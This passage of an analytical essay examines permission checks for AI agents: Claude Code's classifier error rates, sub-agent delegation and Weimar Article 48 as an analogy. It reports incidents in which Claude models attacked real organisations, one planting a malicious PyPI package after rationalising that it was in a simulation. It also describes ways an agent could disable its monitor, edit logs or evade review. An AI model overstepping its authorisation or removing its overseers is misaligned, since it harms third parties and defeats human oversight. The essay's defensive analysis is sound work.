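The rule also doesn't allow the agent to isolate a fourth server, but a flat refusal would be a mistake here, because an attack that spreads to ten machines uses up the allowance just when the company most needs a response. Reaching the limit of three should therefore alert a person. The same applies when information is missing. If the company's records don't list the cost of downtime for a server, Uchibeke's function would deny the isolation and leave the intruder connected. Refusing by default assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is usually true when the proposed action is deleting branches but often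 false when an agent is defending a network.

A related weakness of the envelope formula is that its threshold depends on the severity of the action but not on the cost of waiting. Suppose that isolating the order server costs $1,800 and that an intruder left alone all night would do $20,000 of damage. Isolation then has the lower expected cost when the chance of a real intrusion exceeds 9%. Requiring 97% makes sense only if the engineer is likely to answer before much of the damage occurs. A company whose engineers often miss pages at night should set a lower threshold or permit the one-hour isolation.

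Fixed rules can enforce the limits on number, cost and duration, as long as the agent can't edit the records those rules use. The confidence figure has to come from a model, and a 97% threshold means little unless the model is right about 97% of the time when it gives that figure.

### When an agent hands work to another agent

Agents often split a job among sub-agents, which they start and instruct themselves. This can make an action look more authorized than it is, because the first agent's instructions appear in the sub-agent's session where a user's request would normally be. To a classifier that checked only that session, a user would appear to have asked for exactly that action.

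Claude Code therefore runs the classifier at three points. Before a sub-agent starts, the classifier reviews the task the first agent is giving it, when it can still compare the task with the user's words. While the sub-agent works, its actions go through the same rules as the first agent's, and Claude Code ignores any looser permission setting in the sub-agent's own configuration. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and its report, because something the sub-agent read may have misled it. If this last review finds a problem, the first agent still gets the report with a warning attached, but any harmful action has already taken place.

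By default, the classifier also blocks the agent from launching another autonomous agent that would run without human approval or without isolation from the rest of the computer. Otherwise, an agent could launch another with fewer restrictions than its own.

Uchibeke's specification has no rules yet for passing authority down a chain. Armesto and Kolb supply part of such a rule. They prove that if a new envelope has the same set of available actions as the old one, and each of its conditions is at least as strict, then every action inside it was also inside the old one. A parent agent can therefore safely pass its own conditions, or stricter ones, to its sub-agents. This doesn't limit the total number of actions, because separate limits add up, as they do with an agent's copies. The sub-agents therefore need a shared count that includes the parent's earlier isolations.

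Armesto and Kolb also point out that steps that are permitted separately can be forbidden in combination. An employee may be allowed to draft payments and to approve them, but not to do both for the same payment. If two sub-agents take one step each, neither breaks a rule. The check has to treat them as one party, which requires information showing that they have the same parent.

Even a perfect record of these permissions doesn't show who is legally responsible for each agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* raises the further question of which agent should prevail when two from the same organization take conflicting actions.

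### How often the checks fail

Anthropic published its first error rates in March 2026. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went further than the user had authorized. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

The 17% is the most informative of these figures and the least certain. It rests on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed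 code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

A month later, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that auto mode let through 81% of unauthorized actions, a far higher figure. They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many objects they might refer to and how much was at stake. For each request, the researchers defined which objects the agent was allowed to touch. An AI model then judged every action against that definition, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unauthorized, and auto mode let 115 of them through.

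| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | Unauthorized actions missed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026, real sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| AmPermBench, April 2026, all actions | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |
| AmPermBench, April 2026, only actions the classifier reviewed | 70% of 91 | 32% of 69 |
| AmPermBench tasks, November 2026 | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| The November actions again, with the limits stated | 8% of 24 | 2% of 52 |

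Part of the gap arises because the classifier doesn't check every action. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode approves automatically, and 51 of those edits were unauthorized. Anthropic exempts such edits on the grounds that developers can undo them. That holds for program code, but some of the files in AmPermBench stood for live systems. An operator who exempts a category of actions because it is reversible has to check that this is true in their own setup.

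The 70% figure counts only actions that the classifier reviewed, so gaps in coverage can't explain it. Anthropic uses a branch deletion as an example of what the classifier should block, yet the classifier reviewed every branch deletion in AmPermBench and let 17 of the 22 unauthorized ones pass.

The cases differ more. Each of Anthropic's 52 actions had seemed wrong to someone. AmPermBench deliberately makes the request vague and places permitted objects beside forbidden ones with similar names. Ji and colleagues say this difference means their figure and Anthropic's are not directly comparable. Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had also warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

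The pattern of blocks suggests that the classifier often lacked the information it needed. Overall, auto mode blocked 19% of the unauthorized actions and 20% of the authorized ones, so a block was almost no indication of whether an action was allowed. It did better on job cancellations, blocking 15 of 32 unauthorized ones and only 6 of 57 authorized ones.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this explanation directly by running the AmPermBench tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The checkers missed 13 of 24 unauthorized actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code. Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. For instance, a user asked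 the agent to remove old files without saying whose, but the answer key allowed it to remove only the user's own.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and resubmitted the same actions. Misses fell from 67% to 8% in Claude Code, from 92% to between 20% and 26% in Codex, and from 80% to 20% in Qwen Code. Wrongful blocks also fell. Much of the 81% therefore probably reflects restrictions that the original requests didn't state, which is a failure of the authorization more than of the classifier.

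More capable models were not a substitute for clear limits. In Codex and Qwen Code, a stronger checker missed slightly more unauthorized actions. In Claude Code, a stronger model cut the misses from 10 to 1, but only because it declined to answer whenever the second stage called it, and Claude Code treats no answer as a block. With that model, wrongful blocks on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134. Classifier results also varied between runs. Claude Code's default checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 unauthorized actions on three occasions.

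Some errors remained even when the limits were explicit. Codex rates how well the user has authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it rated 30 unauthorized actions low on authorization and medium on risk, and it approved 16 of them. In 15 of those approvals, it noted that the action was reversible or limited. The delegation envelope can make the same error if it requires too little confidence for minor actions. Reversibility is a good reason to ask for less proof that an action is authorized, but the action must still be authorized, so a colleague's files are off limits even when a backup exists.

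The error rates also affect how often a person gets involved. If wrongful blocks were independent, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million tries at Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, and about once in 31 at AmPermBench's 32%. So the fallback will rarely interrupt routine work, but it may bring in a person fairly often when instructions are vague, which is when a person can help most.

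When Yang and colleagues had the three agents redo the 128 tasks with the limits stated, the agents proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs. This is the most encouraging result so far for standing authorizations, because it suggests that clear limits improve an agent's behavior before any check is applied. But the limits were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the benchmark's answer key. Real users have to think of limits in advance, and in Yan's experiment most people who had the chance to write firm rules chose "ask" instead.

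## Weimar Germany's Article 48, clause by clause

Users of AI agents sometimes leave the limits of a permission unstated, as Germany did in the constitution it adopted in 1919. Article 48 gave the president emergency powers and left the details to a later law, which the parliament, the Reichstag, never passed. Germany was a democracy under that constitution until 1933, and is now known as the Weimar Republic for that period. By 1932 the president and his chancellors were making most of the country's laws under Article 48, although a simple majority of the Reichstag could repeal any of them.

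### The article in five parts

The trigger was that public security and order were "seriously disturbed or endangered", but the article didn't define these words. An armed uprising plainly met the condition. A budget deficit was a doubtful case, but the wording didn't rule it out.

The president determined whether Article 48 applied, and the chancellor or a responsible minister had to countersign each decree. This was formally a two-person rule, but the president appointed the chancellor and could dismiss him, so the second signature came from someone who owed his job to the president. The German Historical Museum (DHM) describes the president as a "substitute emperor" whom the constitution's designers intended as a counterweight to parliament.

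Article 48 let the president take whatever measures were necessary to restore order, including using the army and suspending seven basic rights, among them personal liberty, free speech and property. It didn't mention legislation, but governments came to treat decrees as having the force of law. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand und Notverordnungen*, an online edition of the Reichstag's register, lists decrees on bank closures, a fee for trips abroad, foreign films, and the supply of fertilizer and seed for the spring. One decree of March 1932 covered the government's entire revenue and spending for the next three months. Only six of the 42 decrees dated 1931 have titles that mention political violence, weapons or domestic peace.

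Article 48 set no expiry date for the power or for the measures taken under it. A decree lasted until the president withdrew it or the Reichstag demanded its repeal. State governments could also take provisional measures under the article, and some of these were brief. Hamburg banned two newspapers and all Communist meetings in August 1927 and withdrew the whole decree in October. Other decrees stayed in force for years after the crisis had ended. In March 1931 the president repealed seven that dated from 1923 and 1924, including one on minting small coins.

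The review clause looks strong by comparison. The president had to inform the Reichstag of his measures immediately, and a simple majority could end them without proving that they were illegal. But Article 25 weakened this check by letting the president dissolve the Reichstag, even while it was reviewing his decrees, and call an election within 60 days.

The missing law could have settled all of this. The Reichstag adopted at least two motions asking for it during the 1920s, according to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand*, the register for 1924 to 1928. The chancellor's office also kept a file on the subject. Archivportal-D's *Artikel 48 der Reichsverfassung* lists its contents, which include a judge's 1924 essay on "the missing law" and a 1926 letter from the president to the chancellor. Politicians and officials therefore knew about the gap for most of the republic's life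 and went on using the article without the law.

### July 1930

In March 1930 President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Heinrich Brüning as chancellor. Brüning inherited a budget deficit and about three million unemployed, and had no reliable majority in the Reichstag. *July 1930*, by the association Weimarer Republik e.V., describes what followed.

On July 16 the Reichstag rejected Brüning's bill to cover the deficit and raise taxes, by 256 votes to 193. Brüning decided to enact a modified version anyway, and Hindenburg issued it as a decree under Article 48. No government had used the article before to enact a bill that the Reichstag had just voted down, and the constitution may not have allowed it.

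Two days later the Reichstag used its power of review, voting 236 to 221 for a motion by the Social Democrats, the largest party, to repeal the decree. Brüning already had with him the president's order dissolving the Reichstag. Time's *Hindenburg into Dictator* (1930) describes him drawing it from a red dispatch case and reading it out while deputies shouted "Down with Hindenburg!"

Hindenburg then reissued the measures in a new version dated July 26. The election was on September 14, so for at least seven weeks there was no Reichstag to repeal them.

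The repeal had worked as Article 48 provided, and it kept the measures out of force for eight days. As a result, the deputies lost their seats, and many did not win them back in the election that followed. The Nazi party went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats and the moderate right lost ground, while the Communists gained. Any party considering another repeal now had to think about what another election might bring.

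### December 1930 and after

On December 1, within three months of the election, Hindenburg signed a large package of economic decrees. The Communists, the Nazis and the right-wing German Nationals each moved to repeal it, but on December 6 the Reichstag rejected their motions by 292 votes to 254. It also rejected motions against the reissued July decree, which the previous Reichstag had been dissolved for opposing.

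The Social Democrats had led the repeal in July, but in December they voted against one. *December 1930* (Weimarer Republik e.V.) attributes this to the risk of another dissolution. The party may also have been motivated by concessions it had negotiated in the package, such as freeing the unemployed from health insurance contributions. But it negotiated from a weak position, because Hindenburg had shown in July that he would dissolve the Reichstag over a repeal and so didn't have to do it again in December.

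The historian Winfried Baumgart describes the routine in *Zwischen den Kriegen* ("Between the Wars"). Brüning worked out his program in cabinet, with the president's backing and without regard to parliament, and then brought it before the Reichstag piece by piece as decrees. The Reichstag regularly approved them afterward with Social Democratic votes. This was formally ratification, but a party that approves a measure because the alternative is an election likely to favor the Nazis hasn't necessarily judged it justified.

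| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Laws it passed | Decrees under Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 42 to 44 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 |

Sources differ slightly on the number of decrees in 1931. Schneider (1953), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, a jurist's study of the Enabling Act, counts 42, which matches the register, while other tallies give 44. The difference doesn't affect the trend, from about twenty Reichstag laws for each decree in 1930 to twelve decrees for each law in 1932.

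These counts are a poor measure of how much each decree changed. Some decrees combined measures on taxes, wages, courts and the press, while others only withdrew earlier decrees. Schneider adds that the decrees increasingly authorized the cabinet to issue further rules, and even to amend existing ones. The yearly totals do not include the cabinet's rules.

The fall in sitting days matters as much as the rise in decrees, because a parliament that rarely meets can only review decrees late. The Reichstag didn't vote on repealing the major economic decree of June 5, 1931, until October, when it rejected the motions by 334 votes to 233. A motion to repeal every emergency decree since February 10 failed by a similar margin. The vote on the new October decree was closer, at 302 to 246 with 20 abstentions. By then, banks and employers had been working under some of the measures for months, which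 is itself a reason not to repeal them.

Even with an overwhelming majority, the Reichstag could not repeal a decree if the president dissolved it first. In September 1932 Franz von Papen, Brüning's successor, had almost no support in a Reichstag elected that summer. The Communists moved to repeal two new economic decrees, and on September 12 the house began to vote. Papen put a dissolution order on the desk of Hermann Göring, the Nazi who presided over the session, but Göring carried on with the vote. Weimarer Republik e.V., in *September 1932*, reports that 512 of the 560 votes counted were for repeal. The vote had no legal effect because the order had already dissolved the Reichstag. Hindenburg stated in the order that he was dissolving the Reichstag because of the danger that it would demand the repeal of his decree.

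### The Fire Decree and the Enabling Act

Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler as chancellor on January 30, 1933. By March 23 the president had issued 20 more decrees under Article 48, according to *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (Morsey 2010), a collection of documents on the Enabling Act. The most important was the Reichstag Fire Decree, which Hindenburg signed on February 28, the day after a fire damaged the Reichstag building. The Nazis called the fire the start of a Communist revolution. The decree suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly, protection from arbitrary arrest, and the privacy of letters and telephone calls.

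Morsey describes the decree as the start of a permanent state of emergency and as the real constitution of the Nazi state. One of Hindenburg's senior officials later claimed that the government had soon withdrawn it, but Schneider points out that nobody ever repealed or even narrowed it.

The decree also removed the upper house, the Reichsrat, as an independent reviewer. One section let the national government take over a state's powers "temporarily" if that state failed to keep order. Hitler's government used it to install commissioners in states that the Nazis did not yet run, including Bavaria and Saxony. Reichsrat delegates voted as their state governments instructed, so controlling the states gave Hitler's government control of the Reichsrat.

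The Enabling Act, which the Reichstag passed on March 23, was a constitutional amendment rather than an Article 48 decree. It let the cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, including laws that departed from the constitution. An amendment required two thirds of the Reichstag's members to be present and two thirds of those present to agree. The government kept out all 81 Communist deputies, many of whom were already under arrest, and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were in custody or had fled. A new rule also let Göring count absent members as present.

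The Enabling Act passed by 444 votes to 94. Those 444 votes would have exceeded the required 432 even if all 647 members had attended and every missing member had voted no. The deciding votes came from the Catholic Center Party and smaller moderate parties, whose deputies voted amid threats and after hearing promises from Hitler. Brüning, by then a Center deputy, recalled that Hitler had agreed to promise in writing to undo the Fire Decree's restrictions on civil liberties, but the letter never came. The Reichsrat let the act through the same evening, unanimously and without debate.

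On paper, the act had more limits than Article 48. It was to lapse on April 1, 1937, or earlier if another government replaced "the present" one. The cabinet could not use it to alter the Reichstag or the Reichsrat as institutions, and the president was to keep his rights. Schneider follows each limit to its end:

- When Alfred Hugenberg, the leader of Hitler's coalition partner, left the cabinet in June 1933, the prevailing view was that the government remained the same as long as Hitler was chancellor. An enabling act of October 1923 had been stricter, since it also lapsed if the parties in the government changed.
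- In July 1933 the cabinet banned every party except the Nazis, so the Reichstag survived as an institution but contained no opposition.
- The Reichsrat agreed to its own abolition in February 1934.
- Hindenburg died in August 1934, and Hitler combined the presidency with his own office.

The act's four-year term did not limit it either. An all-Nazi Reichstag extended the act in January 1937 and again, ahead of time, in January 1939, the second time to May 10, 1943. On that date Hitler extended it by his own decree. Schneider compares this to Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. An expiry date can limit a power only if someone other than its holder decides whether to renew it.

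Hitler had told the Reichstag that he would use the act only for vital measures. His cabinet made 218 laws under it in 1933 and 190 in 1934. In the twelve years after the act, the Reichstag passed seven laws, two of which extended the act.

### The clause or the politics

*Article 48*, from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM), calls the article a "fatal flaw" in the constitution. It argues that the article made it easy to bypass parliament, and that doing so became a hard habit to break and damaged public trust in democracy. Baumgart's criticism is more specific. The Reichstag could demand the repeal of a decree, but the president could then dissolve the Reichstag and force the decree through. Baumgart thinks this combination of powers proved disastrous, and that the constitution's framers surely never intended it.

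Friedrich Ebert's presidency is the main evidence against blaming the clause alone. Ebert, a Social Democrat and the first president, invoked the article 136 times. The museum counts 63 uses in 1923 and 1924, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr industrial region, prices ran out of control, and extremists on the left and the right tried to seize power. Ebert had the same vague trigger and the same power to dissolve the Reichstag as his successor. But he acted in agreement with the government and parliament, and he gave up his special powers each time after a short period. His decrees probably helped the republic survive that crisis.

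Ebert gave back the powers but left some of the measures in force. His decrees on coinage and foreign assets lasted until Hindenburg repealed them in 1931. He also used the article for economic problems, which gave Brüning a precedent. In Morsey's view, the 136 decrees, together with six enabling acts from the same years, had already accustomed Germans to seeing the Reichstag set aside. Ebert's restraint shows that the article did not have to destroy the republic, but using it so often may still have done harm.

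The rival reading blames the parties and the president. Baumgart notes that about a third of voters consistently supported parties hostile to the republic. The last majority government fell in March 1930 because the Social Democrats, who were close to the unions, and the German People's Party, which was close to heavy industry, would not compromise. After September 1930, the parties that could have combined to repeal a decree could never have governed together. On this reading, a deadlocked parliament would have produced some kind of crisis under any constitution.

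Hindenburg also did not use the power neutrally. Historians have established that people around him were planning to govern through Article 48 as early as 1929, before the crisis that supposedly required it. He appointed Brüning on the condition that Brüning govern without the Social Democrats, which ruled out the most likely majority. Brüning was not simply a reluctant participant either. According to his memoirs, he told Hindenburg in autumn 1931 that he had cut parliament's powers back to their level under Bismarck.

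The events of July 1930 support both readings. The Social Democrats had offered another way to cover the deficit, and Brüning refused it. Accepting would have lost him the German People's Party's support, and Hindenburg opposed governing with the left, so politics greatly narrowed his choices. But without decree powers, he would have had to find a majority or resign. Article 48 made compromise less necessary, though it did not create the deadlock. Baumgart himself warns that no serious historian would claim that rule by decree under Brüning had to end in Hitler's dictatorship.

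The political reading probably better explains why the republic fell, because the same clause had such different results under two presidents. The clause still deserves more attention from anyone writing an authorization, because its drafters could decide what a president would be able to do to the Reichstag but not who would be president ten years later.

### What France and Germany changed

Later constitution writers worked on this point. Article 16 of the French constitution of 1958 also gives a president sweeping emergency powers, but its trigger is narrower than Article 48's. The nation or its institutions must face a serious and immediate threat, and the regular working of public authorities must have broken down, so a lost budget vote would not qualify. The president must first consult the prime minister, the presidents of both houses and the Constitutional Council, and the measures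 must aim to restore the normal working of institutions. Most importantly, the president may not dissolve the National Assembly while using these powers. Since a 2008 amendment, sixty members of either house can ask the Constitutional Council, after thirty days, to state publicly whether the conditions still hold.

The French president must consult others before invoking Article 16, but he still does not need their agreement. The article therefore protects the reviewers much better than it prevents a doubtful declaration.

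West Germany's constitution of 1949, the Basic Law, went further and left the president with little executive power. To deal with the deadlock, it allows parliament to remove a chancellor only by electing a successor at the same time, so parties that agree only on opposing a government can no longer bring it down. Emergency provisions added in 1968 rule out dissolving parliament while the country is under armed attack.

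Another change was a response to the Enabling Act. Most Weimar jurists held that a two-thirds majority could amend anything, including democracy itself. Carl Schmitt was among the few who disagreed, and Schneider notes that Article 79 of the Basic Law adopted their view. It protects some principles, including the federal structure, from any amendment. Such an act could not lawfully pass today, even with the 444 votes it received in 1933.

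### Protecting the reviewer

Article 48 gave the Reichstag full information and a decisive vote, but the review still failed because the president could dissolve the Reichstag. He did so only a few times. For most of 1931 the possibility was enough to keep the Reichstag from overturning his decrees, so its record from that year looks like steady approval. An operator who sees that staff never overturn an agent's actions should find out what overturning one would involve. If reversing the server agent's decisions means taking the whole security system offline, or displeasing the manager who bought it, the lack of reversals is little evidence that the agent acted well.

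An AI agent may have its own ways to remove a reviewer, even though it can't call an election. It might switch off the monitor, edit the log, or change the settings that decide which actions a person reviews. Claude Code guards against the last of these by not automatically approving changes to the agent's own configuration. The route can also be less direct. Under the Fire Decree, power over the states turned out to be power over the upper house. Similarly, a server agent that may isolate any machine could isolate the one that runs its monitor, so its scope has to exclude that machine by name.

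The reissued decree of July 26 shows the need for another rule. If staff reverse an action, the agent must not be able to repeat it in slightly different form through a new session or a sub-agent that has no record of the reversal. The reversal should stay in force until the people who made it, or someone with authority over them, withdraws it.

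## Who decides that the condition has been met

Under Article 48, the German president could decide that public order was in danger and then use the powers that this decision gave him. Carl Schmitt, a jurist who thought nobody could write rules for a crisis, had made that combination the mark of supreme power. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." An AI agent that decides whether its own trigger has been met also both makes the decision and acts on it, on a small scale, but its operator can separate the two roles.

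### Schmitt and the Roman alternative

Schmitt reasoned that when a constitution sets a condition such as danger to public order, somebody has to decide whether a particular riot or bank failure meets it. The drafters can't decide this beforehand, because an emergency is the kind of event they failed to foresee. At most they can name the person who may act. That person then decides both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it, so the ordinary rules hold only as long as he leaves them in force.

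Rome gave those two decisions to different people, so the senators who declared an emergency gained no command from it. The dictator they called for also received a specific task, such as fighting a war or just holding elections while both consuls were away. In *Dictatorship* (1921), Schmitt called such a dictator "commissarial", meaning that he acts on someone else's commission and suspends parts of the constitution to protect it.

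Schmitt could reply that Rome only moved sovereignty to the Senate, since the Senate decided on the exception. But Schmitt's sovereign also decides how to respond, and the Senate left most of that decision to the dictator. Someone who can declare an emergency but can't exploit it has much less reason to declare a false one.

A better objection comes from Rome, where the Senate's consent no longer meant anything once Sulla and Caesar had armies it could not resist. Sulla became dictator in 82 BC, after winning a civil war, and the six-month limit didn't apply to him. Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Weimar's president got a similar result without an army, because he could dismiss the chancellor whose signature he needed.

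Separating the person who decides from the person who acts therefore guards against self-serving declarations, provided that the second can't replace or intimidate the first. It doesn't solve the other problem Schmitt raised, that somebody must deal with the case nobody foresaw. A state under attack has to decide such a case, but the operator of an AI agent can often leave it undecided by excluding unforeseen cases from the permission and having the agent stop when it meets one.

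The operator can let the acting agent decide whether the condition has been met, or give that decision to a separate system or a person. The server agent from the earlier examples makes the decision itself, since it finds the intrusion and then shuts down the machine.

### Whether models know when to ask

An agent that decides for itself whether a condition has been met has to recognize when it lacks permission and when it lacks a fact. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this with 156 short scenarios involving files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each gives a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. "May I permanently delete this file?" asks for permission, while "Which of the two files do you mean?" asks for a fact. Under a standing authorization, asking for permission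 concerns the authorization's scope, while asking for a fact concerns whether its condition has been met.

The core of the test is 48 matched pairs of scenarios, each meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair, the agent proposes to move a meeting. The user asked for that in one version, but asked only for a list of conflicts in the other. Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times. The table gives the change in how often they chose to act.

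| What changed within the pair | Change in how often models acted, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user had not asked for the action | Down 78 to 100 |
| The action could not be undone | Down 17 to 63 |
| A mistake would cost more | Down 0 to 65 |
| Other people would see the result | Between down 17 and up 2 |

The models were strictest about actions nobody had requested, and stricter than the three computer science students who supplied the human answers. A majority of the students would have acted in 8 of the 12 such cases. The effects of cost and reversibility are less certain, because 13 of the 24 pairs testing them also differed in some other way.

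The ten models agreed with the students 51% to 73% of the time. To test how much such a score shows, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looks for phrases suggesting risk or missing information. It agreed with the students 69% of the time, a higher rate than eight of the models, yet its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The models' answers moved in the intended direction in 22 to 34 pairs. A company that chose a model by its agreement score could therefore get one whose decisions barely depend on what is at stake. The highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, acted equally often in both versions of all 12 pairs that varied how serious a mistake would be.

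Wording also mattered. When Pochampally put the same question in five equivalent formats, one model's rate of acting shifted by 52.5 percentage points, but another's by only 4.2.

In a follow-up, the models had to carry out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools. All ten asked the user less often than they had when judging a proposed action, which is the most important result for agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. The tasks differed from the judgments in several ways, such as not mentioning permission, so the cause of the drop is unknown. Still, a model's answers to a questionnaire about caution are poor evidence of how cautiously it will work.

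The benchmark provides little evidence about requests for missing facts, because the students' majority answer was to ask for a fact in only 8 scenarios, too few to rank the models. The students also disagreed with one another fairly often, and Pochampally treats their answers as a reference point, not the truth.

The difficulty almost vanished when three of the models received written policies that determined the right decision. They scored between 97% and 100%, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. Yang and colleagues similarly found that agents stopped proposing unauthorized actions once the limits were stated. But the models in these cases could rely on the facts they were given, whereas an agent at work has to establish the facts itself. Models failed badly at that in a series of cybersecurity tests in 2026.

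### Permission that rested on a false fact

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents involving four versions of its Claude models. The incidents occurred during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model attacks a fictional company's network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet, and the models broke into real organizations' systems.

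Breaking into a computer was permissible only because the computer was supposed to be imaginary. That condition was false, and the people who had stated it were better placed to check it than the models were. Those people also never said which systems the models were allowed to access. But the models had plenty of evidence that something was wrong, and most of them explained it away.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It planned to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and wait for the fictional company to install it. While trying to register an account, the model noted that the site's defenses against bots smelled "like the REAL internet". It next reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on the outside world, but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation and carried on. The model had stated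 the rule correctly, but it settled the factual question of whether PyPI was real in the way that let it finish its task.

The model published the package more than a thousand actions later. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

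The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real and decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realized its error, but in most reruns from that stage it continued the attack. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the test network could reach it and its name matched the fictional target's. It never checked whether its permission covered a real company.

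In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave a first account of three of the cases. At the time, the company thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it regretted relying on the models' stated beliefs and described the behavior as biased reasoning and recklessness.

Experiments on the Mythos 5 record support the change of view. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. The model said its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but the share in which it took actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model's belief had governed its actions, that share should have fallen sharply. An explicit notice that the system was a live host on the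 public internet stopped the model from trying to upload by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it then looked for a simulated route instead.

Timing also made a large difference. Anthropic inserted a message telling the model to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the message came immediately before its next action, and in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. An operator who wants an agent to check a condition should therefore have it check just before the action that depends on it, since a check at the start of a ten-hour task may have little effect by the end.

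These reruns start in the middle of an attack, which may make the model look more persistent than it would be from a fresh start. Other AI models graded most of the results. METR, an independent evaluation group, has an agreement to investigate the incidents. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic's newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

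This kind of overreach can happen without a false premise. The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

### Giving the determination to a second system

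One of Anthropic's experiments amounts to a test of the Roman arrangement. The researchers showed the results that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the model that had no attack to complete. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in about 1% of its actions. The copies were no more capable than the original, so the gap comes from the context in which the model saw the evidence, including its commitment to a plan.

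The comparison slightly favors the copies, because the researchers asked them directly whether each result looked real, while the original had to raise the question itself. The 79% would also mean less if the copies called simulated systems real just as readily. Even so, a second copy with no stake in the task costs little to run, and an operator could ask it whether the results look real before any serious action.

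What the second system reads affects whether it catches a problem. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. A monitor that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed Mythos 5's behavior, because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated and no real harm was occurring. Claude Code's permission classifier, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents. A newer set of monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably, though Anthropic ran all these tests when it already knew about the incidents.

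The Senate had the same weakness whenever it depended on a consul's report of the danger. The second system should read the network records itself, not the server agent's summary of them, and it should run where the agent can't change it. The researcher Burak Oktenli argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that safeguards inside an AI system share its blind spots, so an adversary who can mislead the system can often mislead the safeguard too. Oktenli would put the binding check outside the model, at the point of action, and preferably anchor it in hardware.

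### Aegis and Patriot

Armed forces have let machines act on preset conditions for decades, mainly because an incoming missile leaves too little time for people to discuss a response. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that older systems such as the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot run on fixed if-then code. Engineers can trace why an input produced a particular output, which they usually can't do with a modern AI model.

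Aegis tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and directs a warship's weapons against them. Its crew can enter "doctrine statements", rules that tell the system how to treat contacts based on characteristics such as speed, altitude, heading, distance, and response to a radio query asking whether they are friendly. Some statements only label a contact as hostile, while others let the ship fire. In the most automatic mode, Aegis engages any contact that fits an active firing statement unless someone intervenes. The captain decides which statements are active, and the crew can block all firing with a physical switch.

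The captain who activates a statement has written or approved the trigger. Aegis then determines whether a contact meets it, using criteria so narrow, such as a speed limit, that little discretion remains. But the captain can't know in advance whether everything that fits the description will be a missile.

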